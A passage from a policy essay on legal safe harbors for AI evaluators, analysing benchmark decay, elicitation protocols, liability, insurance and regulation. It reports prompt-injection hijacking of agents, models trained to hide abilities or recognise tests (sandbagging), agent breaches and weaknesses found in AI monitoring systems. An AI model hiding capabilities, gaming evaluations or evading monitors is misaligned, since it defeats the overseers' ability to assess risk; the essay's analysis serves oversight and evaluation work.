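The U.S. AI Safety Institute found a similar jump when it tested whether instructions hidden in material such as an email could turn an AI agent against its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the strongest attack in the published test worked 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After specialists, including some from the UK's AI institute, wrote new attacks for this model, the strongest one worked 81% of the time. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

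None of these results shows how much ability remained hidden, because nobody knew everything the models could do. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by training models to hide an ability they were known to have, then checking which methods recovered it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only further training recovered the ability from the models that hid it best. An evaluator whose protocol allowed only prompting could have spent all 60 days on it and still missed the coding ability. However, a model trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one that fails for ordinary reasons.

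A protocol can also go out of date by requiring work that no longer helps. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a prompt that once greatly improved performance may no longer have any effect. The evaluator would still have to spend days on that prompt to keep its legal protection.

### A coding test that wore out

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, shows what can happen to a fixed set of tasks that everyone uses. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem reported in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three people checking each one.

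Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem report never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

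That is 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the set. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the maximum.

Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or specific details of the problem report for some tasks, which meant it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a setting that the hidden tests required but the task didn't mention.

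The flawed tests made scores too low, and the leaked answers made them too high. Scores that are too low are the worse problem in a dangerous-capability test, because if the scoring software rejects an attack that would have worked, the evaluator may report that the model lacks the ability.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. That rise came from newer models, so it doesn't measure the effect of elicitation. OpenAI then audited this test as well, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation before the end of 2026. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had such weak tests that an incomplete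 solution could pass.

If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into a safe harbor in 2025 and then followed OpenAI's advice on a replacement, it would have adopted a second test that OpenAI soon rejected.

A test can change even when its tasks stay the same. The research organization Epoch AI runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed" and notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold that models use to work on the tasks. A higher score after that date could reflect a better model, the better scaffold or both.

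Tests that inform safety decisions are also becoming less useful. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have become too easy to be informative, according to a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. In June 2026, METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks without help. If a safe harbor had required that measurement, METR could not have qualified. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research were improving quickly and, in the words of the paper's full title, "getting harder to measure".

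### Doubts about a low-risk finding

An evaluator can follow the best available methods and still doubt that they would reveal a problem. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also describes METR as affirming the low risk but questioning the methodology.

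METR based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions.

When a finding that a model is safe rests mainly on its limited abilities, weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) raises the problem of models recognizing tests when it discusses fixed tests. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use and has auditors try to provoke bad behavior, but it says each approach has limitations.

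If a recognized protocol consisted of methods like these, an evaluator could follow it, share METR's doubts and still have full immunity.

### How the law can freeze methods

Tort law may already discourage new methods. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts judge care largely by custom, and so "tax" innovators and subsidize people who copy conventional methods.

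In their example, a doctor invents a new way to stabilize the heads of patients with back injuries from car accidents. It causes permanent spinal damage in 20 out of 1,000 patients, compared with 50 for the customary treatment, and costs the same. Yet doctors who use the old method might defeat all 50 lawsuits, while those who use the new one might have to compensate all 20 patients. Rules of evidence can make this worse. Many states exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, so the inventor may struggle to prove that the new treatment is better.

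Parchomovsky and Stein think some inventors will respond by making small improvements to conventional methods. Others may develop an invention but never sell it, because they are unlikely to face lawsuits until someone uses it. A Jotwell review of legal scholarship suggests that discouraging medical innovation is probably a more important problem than defensive medicine. Unnecessary tests mostly cost money, but patients' health suffers directly when doctors avoid better treatments.

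A safe harbor could strengthen this effect by writing the custom down and giving immunity to anyone who follows it. For example, Birch, the invented evaluator, faces an expected bill of $500,000 for each miss. Following the 60-day protocol costs Birch $120,000 and leaves a 0.27 chance of a miss. A new method that replaces the protocol's steps might cost the same and cut that chance to 0.10.

| Birch's expected cost | Old protocol | New method |
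|---|---|---|
| Liability for every traced miss | About $257,000 | $170,000 |
| Immunity for the old protocol only | $120,000 | $170,000 |

Switching to the new method would save Birch about $87,000 without the safe harbor but cost it an extra $50,000 with the safe harbor, even though the method would prevent nearly two-thirds of the misses. Birch could complete the protocol and also use the new method, but that would cost $240,000 and provide no extra legal protection. If other evaluators make the same calculation, researchers will find few buyers for better methods.

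Parchomovsky and Stein still expect a large enough improvement to reach the market despite the risk of liability. Their criticism also applies to ordinary negligence law, so rejecting a safe harbor would not solve the problem. Outside medicine, custom is a less reliable defense than in their example, and the tugboat owners were held liable even though they had followed it.

In experiments by Kang and colleagues, auditors became less willing to innovate under a rule that prescribed no steps, so immunity for following a fixed checklist might discourage new methods even more.

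### Europe's car emissions test

A company can also adapt to a fixed procedure for testing its product. For years the European Union measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a set driving pattern. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compared the official figures with fuel use on the road. It found that real emissions exceeded official ones by about 9% for new cars in 2001 and about 42% in 2015.

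Official average emissions for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometer in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. Adding back the gap between official and real emissions gives about 185 and 170 grams. By this rough estimate, official emissions fell by almost 30%, but real emissions fell by only about 8%.

Much of this was legal. Manufacturers could use generous tolerances when they prepared cars for the test, and some fuel-saving technologies worked better in the laboratory than on the road. Volkswagen's diesel scandal, by contrast, involved other pollutants and illegal software that recognized the test and changed how the car ran.

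In 2017 the EU began introducing a much better, more realistic test, and the gap shrank. The ICCT later put it at about 8% for 2018, but by 2022 it had grown to about 14% as the new test began to go out of date.

An AI developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test is in a similar position to the carmaker. If it knows the tasks in advance, it can train the model to do badly on them or refuse them without removing the underlying ability. It might also do this by accident while training the model to behave safely on similar tasks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a related uncertainty about whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

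The comparison with cars may understate the difficulty for AI. The ICCT could measure the gap because drivers know how much fuel they buy, but nobody keeps a similar record of what criminals manage to do with an AI model.

### What shared protocols do well

Supporters of shared protocols can reply that an aging standard may still be better than what many evaluators would do without one. It can teach newcomers, as Frakes and Jena suspect the national standard taught doctors. Even if experts now use better methods, the old one may reveal abilities that a newcomer would otherwise miss.

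Shared methods also make results comparable. If one evaluator gives a model ten attempts and another gives a different model a thousand, the second model's higher score doesn't show that it is more dangerous. A developer can't tell whether this year's model is riskier than last year's if the evaluator changed the tools, prompts and tasks in between. An evaluator can run the old procedure for comparison and a newer one to look for hidden abilities, but it has to pay for both.

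Openness is another advantage. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because it could examine each task, its tests and the original solution. Outsiders would have found it much harder to discover similar flaws in a private test. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgments. A published method at least gives critics something specific to challenge. But publishing the tasks lets models learn the answers. A protocol can reduce this problem by publishing how to build and score tasks while keeping the tasks secret.

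Revision may also be getting easier. OpenAI used AI agents to help audit SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and the agents then ran tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final judgment. Human engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks and found 249 of them broken, compared with 200 for the agents. According to OpenAI, newer models can inspect test problems in much more depth than was practical before. But after a flaw is found, people still have to agree on a replacement and give it legal force.

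Parchomovsky and Stein accept that custom makes cases easier to decide, protects defendants from jurors' biases and makes the law more predictable. They consider these benefits small compared with the value of innovation, because the benefits can't exceed the total social value of tort lawsuits. That comparison is less convincing for AI evaluators, because if unpredictable law leads a careful evaluator to decline a risky job, nobody may use the newer method.

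The strength of this reply also depends on what the protocol tests. Many cyber tasks have a clear result, such as whether the model got into the network, even if researchers disagree about how much effort to put into elicitation. But Cotra finds no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A safe harbor for such tests would give legal protection to methods that experts don't yet trust.

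### The parts that age slowly

Different parts of an assessment need updating at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues would reserve periodic in-depth reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. They recommend continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, including how a model behaves when customers connect to it through their own software. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

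Some parts of a testing protocol will likewise last longer than others. Rules about independence, record-keeping and disclosing refused access should last for years, as should the practice of keeping the final test items separate from those used to improve the prompts. Both of OpenAI's audits showed the need to check whether the scoring software rejects valid solutions, and that need won't disappear either. Specific prompts, tools and training methods are likely to become outdated much sooner.

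Some requirements have a part that lasts and a part that doesn't. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts, n, needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For an ability that appears once in 100 attempts, an evaluator needs 299 attempts. For one that appears once in 1,000, it needs 2,995. The formula won't age, but the rarest ability worth looking for depends on how many attempts a criminal can afford, and that changes with prices. A protocol that stated the formula and told evaluators to use current prices would last longer than one that required 299 attempts.

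A protocol's description of the danger can also stay valid after its test tasks become outdated. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, will still be harmful when today's practice networks have become too easy for models. But the more generally a protocol describes the danger, the more freedom an evaluator has to choose tasks that the model is likely to fail.

Unscripted searching is harder to put into a protocol. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, METR reported in March 2026. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, also in three weeks. A protocol could require three weeks of free searching by experienced staff without naming any technique, so the requirement would go out of date slowly. The evaluator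 could use its records to prove that it had spent the time, but it would be much harder to prove that the staff had tried anything new.

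## Conditions that could keep a safe harbor current, and alternatives to it

A legislature could stop a safe harbor from protecting outdated tests by attaching conditions, such as an expiry date or a duty to deal with known weaknesses. Each condition has a drawback, usually less certainty for evaluators or more work for whoever maintains the protocol. How strict the conditions need to be depends on how quickly the protocol loses its value.

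### An illustration of aging

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 60-day protocol from the effort model loses half its value every year, as people find ways to draw out abilities that its steps don't reveal. After t years, completing it is worth only 60 × 0.5^t days of testing with current methods, and the chance of a miss is

0.5 × exp(−0.6 × 0.5^t)

That chance is 0.27 when the protocol is new, about 0.30 after three months, 0.37 after one year and 0.46 after three. With no testing, it would be 0.50. After three years, an evaluator still spends $120,000 and gets full immunity, but its report is barely more reliable than one from Ash, the invented evaluator that never tests.

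If each new edition restores the protocol's original value, the time between editions has these effects:

| Time between editions | Chance of a miss just before a new edition | Misses in 100 tests spread evenly over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.30 | 29 |
| One year | 0.37 | 33 |
| Three years | 0.46 | 39 |

New editions have to replace old methods, because drafters can't solve the problem by making the test longer. To keep the chance of a miss at 0.27 with the old methods, they would have to require 120 days of testing after one year and 480 days after three, which would cost $960,000. Birch would abandon the protocol soon after the first year, when following it became more expensive than the roughly $245,000 Birch expects to pay without immunity.

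Nobody knows the real rate of aging, and it surely differs between capabilities.

### Expiry dates and scheduled review

A scheduled review requires someone to look at the protocol, while an expiry date ends its recognition unless someone renews it. Expiry puts more pressure on the reviewers, but if they are too busy to act or can't agree, evaluators lose their protection. Under a scheduled review, the old protocol would stay in force.

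California's SB 813 became less specific about timing as it moved through the legislature. Under the first version, the Attorney General would have designated certifiers for three years at a time, with power to revoke a designation sooner. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June 2026 draft required a state commission to review its standards at least once a year and publish the dates when each was adopted and last revised. The signed law, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, directs an agency to "regularly review" its criteria and revise them as appropriate. It sets no interval, so an agency that reviewed them every three years could argue that it had complied.

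The signed law requires each designated IVO to send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods. But the grounds the agency must consider for suspending an IVO don't include outdated methods, which the first version and the federal FRONTIER Act both treated as a reason for revocation. To suspend an IVO for outdated methods, the agency would have to rely on a broader ground, such as doubts about the IVO's competence.

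Loose timing rules do less harm in the signed law than they would have in the first version, because an audit is now only evidence. The hospital's lawyers can still tell the jury that the standard was three years old. A stronger defense would keep the jury from hearing that argument, so it would have a greater need for a firm expiry date.

But revising standards every year is hard. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also worried that the commission might avoid the state's formal rulemaking process, which gives the public notice and a chance to comment. Formal rulemaking makes it harder for a few insiders to write the rules, but it also slows every correction. The signed law relies on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.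 The engineers probably know the latest methods, but they work for the companies whose models the IVOs will assess.

An expiry date can leave people who rely on a legal protection unsure whether they will keep it. A 2015 federal law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. In September 2026, Congress set the law to expire on December 11, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that 35 industry groups were still pressing for an extension weeks before that date. An evaluator that began a 60-day test so close to a safe harbor's expiry would not know whether it would have any protection when it signed the report.

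A grace period for tests already under way would solve that problem. With annual expiry, a three-month grace period would raise the highest chance of a miss in the illustration only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.39. A full year, which Ohio gives companies when a data security framework changes, would raise it to 0.43.

### Known weaknesses

Even annual expiry can be too slow. Google's researchers published a much better way to run Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests about two months after the tests appeared. A safe harbor with a one-year term would have continued for another ten months to protect evaluators that used the original procedure.

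A statute could instead end the protection once a weakness in the protocol is publicly known. It is hard to decide what counts as known. If one conference paper were enough, evaluators would face the same uncertainty as under the state-of-the-art defense. A public register would be clearer. Anyone could submit evidence of a flaw, and an agency would decide whether to list it. Evaluators would then have perhaps 30 days to deal with the flaw or lose protection for the conclusions it affected. If the answers to a set of cyber tasks leaked, for instance, an evaluator that missed the deadline would lose protection for cyber findings based on those tasks but not for its findings on biological weapons.

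Someone would have to judge the submissions quickly, including trivial ones from evaluators hoping to embarrass a rival's favored method. Developers and criminals would also learn from the register what the tests miss. The agency could publish a general description and send the details only to registered evaluators, but then outside researchers couldn't check whether the agency had understood the flaw.

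### Better methods and open-ended testing

Switching to a better method would have cost Birch an extra $50,000 because the safe harbor gave immunity only for the old protocol. If it also covered documented departures that exceed the protocol, Birch would pay $120,000 with either method.

Work beyond the protocol should cause few disputes. Replacing a step is harder to judge, because any evaluator that has missed a capability will claim that its change was an improvement. The statute could require the evaluator to record its reasons for a replacement before it sees the results. Trying both the old and new methods on a model known to have the capability would give better evidence, though this could cost as much as the evaluation.

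Protection alone may not be enough to make evaluators use new methods, since the auditors in Kang and colleagues' study avoided new methods even under a rule that protected their judgment. Advance approval from the body that maintains the protocol might reassure evaluators, but the body would need to answer within days for the approval to be useful during a 60-day test.

A protocol can also reserve some of the time for open-ended testing, using whatever methods the staff think best. Suppose 12 of the 60 days are open-ended and stay as effective as they were, while the prescribed days become less effective. After three years, the chance of a miss would be 0.42 instead of 0.46. With 30 open-ended days, it would be 0.36. Open-ended testing may also find dangers that the drafters left out. A 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers'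 behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

Results would be less comparable, because two evaluators would spend those days differently. The illustration also assumes that a day of free searching is as productive as a day spent on a new protocol. That may be true for the few hundred specialists who do this work now, but a newcomer might learn more by following instructions.

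### Gross negligence and concealment

An evaluator can complete every step of a current protocol and still behave badly. Suppose an evaluator's software crashed in most of the hospital-network tests, and the evaluator recorded each crash as a failure by the model. An exception to the safe harbor for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from reasonable care, would let the hospital sue. It would also make the duty to act on warning signs legally enforceable, at least in the worst cases.

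The drawback is that almost every claimant would allege gross negligence, and the evaluator would have to pay lawyers to respond. A judge could dismiss weak claims early, but a hospital can't describe what went wrong in a test it has never seen. The FRONTIER Act favors the evaluator by limiting access to documents. A fairer compromise would give the hospital the test logs and staff messages about them at the start, and nothing more until the judge had decided whether the claim could continue.

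An exception for concealment burdens honest evaluators less, since they can usually show what they reported. To avoid the weakness in Michigan's drug law, the exception should let the court hearing the lawsuit decide whether the evaluator hid something, without waiting for a regulator to find fraud.

### Protection earned by disclosure

A safe harbor can also reward evaluators for disclosing what their tests did not establish. Brundage and colleagues, who would make protection depend on following best practices, also recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Under a rule combining the two ideas, an evaluator might be protected for a clean report only if the report listed the tools, the number of attempts and the refusals of access behind its finding. If researchers then published an easier way to break into networks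 with the same model, the finding would lapse and the developer would have to commission another test. This could happen several times a year.

Disclosure matters even more after an evaluator discovers its own mistake. Suppose Cedar later realizes that it missed a capability, and it would owe $4 million if somebody else traced harm to that miss. If the chance of that is one in four, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $1 million. Reporting the miss could make a lawsuit almost certain and raise the expected cost to nearly $4 million. A rule that preserved Cedar's immunity if it reported promptly would remove this reason to keep quiet, and the developer could then withdraw the model or add safeguards.

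This protection should cover only evaluators that completed the protocol. Otherwise, Ash could sign reports without testing anything and confess whenever a problem seemed likely to surface.

*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force told AI companies they had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, but named no penalties. By November the task force was considering a more lenient approach. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the website of the software company Emergent, it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that came forward. But EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, described only a November 12 discussion of possible approaches, with no new rule or legal protection.

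A White House memo dated December 7 gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. It does not give companies a year of immunity, and they must still fix the vulnerabilities they report. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, adds that agencies are to review their existing policies and powers immediately. An agency can probably use those powers to drop its own case against a company, but not to cancel a hospital's negligence claim. An evaluator who misses a problem might not qualify for such leniency anyway, because a wrong evaluation report is not a cyber incident.

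Disclosure rules also depend on companies noticing a problem and having a reason to report it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* examines what happened after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If the rules can exclude an actual break-in, they are even more likely to exclude a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

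### Ordinary negligence and damage caps

The simplest alternative is to leave negligence law alone and treat compliance as evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in American negligence cases. Under this approach, no agency would have to keep a safe harbor current, because a jury could hear that the protocol was out of date. Under Connecticut's similar pilot program, certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

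Liability also rises with the risk and leaves AI companies to choose their own precautions, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the report of that name, points out. The comments would let companies divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to outsiders. An evaluator could therefore limit its liability to the developer but not to the hospital.

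Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* criticizes negligence law for holding AI developers liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the claimant can prove it would have prevented the harm. An evaluator that ignored a promising but little-used elicitation method might escape liability for the same reason.

A simple cap on damages would make the riskiest work less frightening, but it performs badly in the effort model. Suppose evaluators pay for every traced miss and a developer offers $200,000 for a test. The job would be worthwhile for Cedar only if a cap reduced what it owes from $4 million to $1.6 million. At that level, Cedar's cheapest choice is to do no testing and accept the expected liability.

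A liability cap works better if evaluators must complete the protocol to qualify for it. With a $1 million cap that applied only after the 60-day protocol, Cedar would spend $120,000 on the test and expect to pay about $69,000 for misses. It could take the job, and the hospital could still recover some damages. But Cedar would have no reason to keep testing past day 60, so the protocol would need the same expiry dates and exceptions as under full immunity.

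### Compulsory insurance

Under most IVO proposals, developers choose and pay the organizations that assess them. AI Frontiers argues that this gives IVOs a reason to be lenient, and would require liability insurance instead. Insurers would have no reason to understate the risk, because they would have to pay if a disaster happened.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm even though insured people may take less care. One important case is a company too poor to pay for the harm it could cause. An Institute for Law and AI blog post, written by someone who works for an AI insurer, makes a similar argument using fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets no reward for also protecting the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't burn.

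Small evaluators fit the first case well. One with $400,000 in assets has little to fear from a $4 million judgment. If it had to carry $4 million of insurance, and one in four of its misses were traced to it, the insurer would expect to pay $500,000 for an untested model and about $200,000 after 92 days of testing. A premium that reflected this difference would make the testing worthwhile. But testing and insurance together would cost the evaluator about $383,000, so it too would turn down the $200,000 job.

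An insurance premium can reward testing only if the insurer can see how much testing was done. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers often can't tell which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and in that time insurers learned to price the risk but not to verify their customers' security. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, because nobody can rely on coverage that may be withdrawn.

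Compensating victims of the largest disasters may require money from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments, but could lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. The bonds could compensate victims without a trial over who was careless. Because the payout wouldn't depend on carelessness, the bonds would give an evaluator no direct incentive to test well.

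### Discipline by a regulator

Lawsuits, caps and insurance all depend on someone tracing harm to a model or a report. If the chance of tracing a miss fell to one in 40, an insurer would expect to pay only $50,000 for an evaluator that tested nothing, and would hardly care whether the evaluator improved. Insuring the developer helps a little, because the insurer may have to pay once someone identifies the model, even if nobody discovers that an evaluator missed the capability. But the insurer pays nothing if the victim never learns which model the attacker used.

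A regulator can act before anyone is harmed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices. Private verifiers could help, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Such a regulator could also check evaluators' logs and repeat some of their tests. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. These could serve a similar purpose, but without a regulator's powers.

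Suppose a regulator retested one in five models with current methods, found every miss, and charged the evaluator $4 million for each. Even if no victim sued, Cedar would test for about 69 days. At $120,000 per retest, the program would cost about $24,000 for each original report. But an automatic charge would punish bad luck as well as carelessness, so a fair regulator would excuse evaluators that had used the best methods reasonably available at the time. The regulator would then have to resolve many of the same arguments about reasonable care as a court, but it could do so without waiting for an attack.

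Regulators could also test whether a protocol still works by planting abilities in models, much as *The Elicitation Game* did, and checking whether evaluators find them. In the aging illustration, a new 60-day protocol misses an ability that is present about 55% of the time, and a three-year-old one misses it about 93% of the time. If evaluators tested ten models with planted abilities, they would miss the ability in at least nine about 84% of the time with the old protocol but only about 2% of the time with the new one. Missing at least nine would therefore be a good reason to end the protocol's recognition before its expiry date.

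Ten such tests would cost $1.2 million, although evaluators that use the same protocol could share the work. The evaluators would also have to believe they were testing ordinary models, so developers would need to help deceive them. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so passing the test would not prove that the protocol finds the abilities that matter.

A regulator's discipline does not compensate the hospital, which would still need a claim against the developer, or an insurance fund, to recover its losses.
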